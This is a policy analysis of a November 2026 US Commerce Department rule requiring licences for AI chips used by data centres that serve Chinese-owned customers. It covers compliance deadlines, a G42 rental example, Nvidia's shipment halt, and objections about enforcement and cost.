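The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres and chip exporters to check thoroughly whether anyone in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries owns or controls their customers, even through intermediaries. An operator needs to trace a customer's owners up to the ultimate parent rather than rely on its registered address. This can be difficult when a company has changed hands through holding companies, as Megaspeed had.

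The licence requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a small Chinese shareholding does not trigger it by itself. Such a shareholding does give the operator a reason to ask who makes the customer's decisions. A harder case is a start-up whose Chinese founders have moved its head office to Singapore. If it has no Chinese parent and the move is genuine, the headquarters test may not cover it, even if most of its engineers are still in China.

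When BIS relaxed its controls in January 2026, it required Chinese buyers to screen remote users, according to the Federal Register. The November rule makes customer checks important for many more operators, including some that have never applied for a US licence.

Under the reporting condition for American buyers, whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must make the report, such as a server maker that ships to Microsoft in Malaysia. This gives BIS a record of deliveries that it would otherwise lose by dropping the licence, and inspectors could later compare that record with the servers in the building. But the report covers the buyer of the chips, so BIS would still need another way to check who rents them.

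Operators also can't avoid the licence requirement by putting American chips into foreign-made machines. The EAR normally do not apply to a foreign product if controlled American parts make up a small enough share of its value, but Morrison Foerster point out that re-exporters can't use this allowance if they know that a data centre will use the chips in a way that needs a licence.

### When each part takes effect

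BIS dated its press release 15 November, filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November and published it on 19 November, when it took effect. The table shows the dates that follow from the rule's published terms.

| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| Licence for new chips going to data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies | 19 November 2026 |
| Licence for exports to the five countries | 19 November 2026 |
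| End of the grace period for qualifying shipments already on their way | 19 December 2026 |
| End of public comments | 19 January 2027 |
| Deadline for data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies | 17 February 2027 |

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the 90-day period as time for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales to get licences, but BIS gave the 90 days only to data centres that were already serving Chinese companies when it published the rule. A seller that relied on the article might think it could ship servers to Malaysia without a licence until February. The article also places the affected data centres in arms-embargoed countries, but the restriction depends on whether the customer is headquartered in one, and the data centre is usually somewhere else.

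Existing operators must have their licences by 17 February, so applying by then is not enough. Those that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions". BIS has not specified the restrictions, but the obvious one is to refuse the operator more chips. That would badly hurt a growing cloud company but have little effect on one that already has all the chips it needs.

Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". An operator that followed the 2009 and 2014 opinions has a good argument that it did nothing wrong when it signed its contracts. The argument is weaker if it continues the service after February without a licence.

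Johnson explains that an interim final rule lets an agency skip much of the usual process, and that agencies often use one in emergencies. BIS can still change the rule after reading the comments.

### A Chinese-owned customer at G42

Suppose G42 wants to rent 1,000 B200 chips in Abu Dhabi to the Dubai subsidiary of a Chinese internet company. Each chip has a TPP of about 36,000, so the total is about 36 million, three times the threshold. The subsidiary will use the chips to train a language model, so the exemption for recommendation systems does not apply.

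The table compares the law before and after the November rule. The earlier period starts on 10 July 2026, when G42 stopped needing a licence for its own chips. The table assumes that G42 has no other Chinese customers.

| Transaction | 10 July to 18 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| G42 orders 1,000 chips to rent to the subsidiary | No licence | The supplier needs a licence if it knows the plan |
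| G42 buys the chips for Emirati customers, then rents them to the subsidiary | No licence | G42 needs a licence |
| The subsidiary was already renting the chips before 19 November | No licence | G42 needs a licence by 17 February 2027 |
| The subsidiary rents only 300 chips (10.8 million TPP) | No licence | No licence |
| G42 sells the servers to the subsidiary | Licence | Licence |

The last row is the same in both periods because in that case the subsidiary would receive the chips, and it has a Chinese parent. The subsidiary is also not on the list of approved buyers in the UAE.

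G42's approval does not exempt it in the other cases. The July rule removed the requirement that arose from sending chips to the UAE, but the remote-access provision is an end-use control in section 744.24 of the EAR, and BIS had warned in July that approved buyers must still follow Part 744. The same applies to Microsoft, OpenAI and the other American companies on the UAE list.

Since November, the same answers have applied to an Indian operator. Before then, it could have rented the 1,000 chips to a Chinese-owned company without a US licence, and BIS would have had no licence conditions it could use to stop the rental.

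BIS can enforce the rule more easily against G42 than against an Indian operator. G42's approval expires on 6 April 2027, seven weeks after the February deadline, so BIS can ask G42 about its Chinese customers before deciding whether to renew. An Indian operator has no approval to renew, so BIS would first have to find the rental, then either refuse a licence that the operator might never have requested or blacklist the operator.

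### Nvidia's halt and other early effects

Within a week of the rule taking effect, Nvidia reportedly told the companies that build servers with its chips to halt deliveries to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, relays the account from the Financial Times, which spoke to three people familiar with the matter. Dell and Supermicro told customers in the four countries that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary while the companies worked out how to comply.

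A pause would be sensible because the rule took effect three days after BIS made the text public. Most non-American buyers now need a licence, and a seller that ships before checking whether one is required could be breaking the law. If the halt also covers American companies, it goes further than BIS required. The report did not mention Brazil, though the same licence requirement applies there.

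The halt also suggests that Nvidia could hold up a suspicious order even when another company is selling the server, since it was evidently able to stop other manufacturers' deliveries to four countries at once. Jensen Huang has blamed smuggling on the complexity of the supply chain. The halt does not refute his explanation, because stopping every order is much easier than finding the dishonest buyer among hundreds of honest ones.

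Singapore is reviewing the new controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). A Malaysian cloud company with local customers has to wait for licences before it can expand. One with large Chinese customers also needs permission to keep serving them. Such customers dominate Southeast Asia's market for rented computing power. If BIS refuses many of the February applications, some data centres could have thousands of working chips and few customers for them.

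Smugglers have a different reason to leave Southeast Asia. Their front companies there could order servers without applying to BIS for a licence, and now they generally can't. They could move to Europe, where an ordinary buyer in Germany, Poland or most other European Union countries needs no licence for advanced chips. A front company there could place the same kind of order that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case, and the servers would then travel to China directly or through another trading hub.

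An extra flight costs little compared with the premium that restricted chips have fetched in China. Setting up a convincing buyer may be harder, since brokers would need new suppliers, warehouses and freight companies. A gap between China's trade records and a European country's, like the one for Malaysia, could reveal that smuggling had shifted to that country. A sudden rise in orders from small European resellers would be an earlier warning, because sellers could notice it before the chips left.

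BIS can add countries to the list of five, but adding Germany would be much harder than adding Thailand. Even if BIS does add a country, smugglers could move to another one.

### Objections to the rule

John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He said China had been exploiting gaps in the controls for years.

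#### The choice of countries

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS did not give separate evidence for each of the five countries. BIS answers that the countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", which only restates its conclusion. A busy port or a growing data-centre industry does not show that a government tolerates smuggling.

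The public evidence is fairly good for four of the five countries. Megaspeed is based in Singapore and has data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Malaysian customs officers have seized undeclared AI servers, and two alleged smuggling schemes used supposed customers in Thailand. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain, because none of the largest public cases centres on it. BIS may have intelligence that it can't publish, but a short unclassified summary would have made the choice easier to defend.

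India is not among the five added countries, although a Mumbai company reportedly sent 1,111 AI servers to Russia in 2024, a clearer example of diversion than any publicly known case in Brazil. BIS has not explained the omission, which may reflect the small known flow of chips from India to China or India's importance to Washington.

#### Enforcement

Bureaucracy Times also questions how much new licences can achieve compared with better enforcement of the old rules. Smuggling chips from Malaysia to China was already illegal. But a licence application gives BIS the buyer's name before the servers leave, so BIS can check intelligence reports or send someone to the site first. In the Supermicro case, the manufacturer alone could decide whether to believe the buyer.

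But people who lie to a manufacturer can also lie to BIS, and each application takes staff time. BIS had only about a dozen export control officers abroad in 2024. If honest companies file many applications for the new licences, officials could have less time for suspicious ones, unless BIS hires more people or approves familiar buyers quickly.

Renting computing power is harder to police than shipping chips, because neither inspecting the chips nor checking their location would expose a Chinese company that rents through several firms claiming to be Singaporean. The best evidence is in the operator's own records of payments, logins and computing use, but the operator risks losing a customer if it examines them closely.

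Operators can easily spot large rentals. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, renting 758 H100s would cost about $1.1 million a month. An operator can reasonably find out who is paying a bill of that size. If it chooses not to, BIS can argue that it ignored an obvious warning.

BIS responds to doubts about enforcement mostly by threatening punishment. It can blacklist foreign companies that help evade the rule or temporarily ban exports to them, and it says it will consider import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. These threats should matter more to large operators than to front companies.

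#### Cost

The main expense for honest operators is tracing their customers' owners. They also need to do some checking of small customers, because several could together exceed the threshold. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would treat those sites as linked, and whether to separate the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. Separate systems are easier to audit, but they make it harder to move work from a busy site to an idle one.

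BIS has limited these burdens with the threshold, the exemption for recommendation systems and the exclusion for American buyers. The exclusion also gives American companies a commercial advantage. A Malaysian cloud company may lose a contract while it waits for a licence, because an American rival needs only a report from its supplier and can start work sooner. Washington can defend this on security grounds, because US courts can punish the American company's head office. That argument will be harder to make to Malaysia's government, whose help BIS needs to inspect data centres there.
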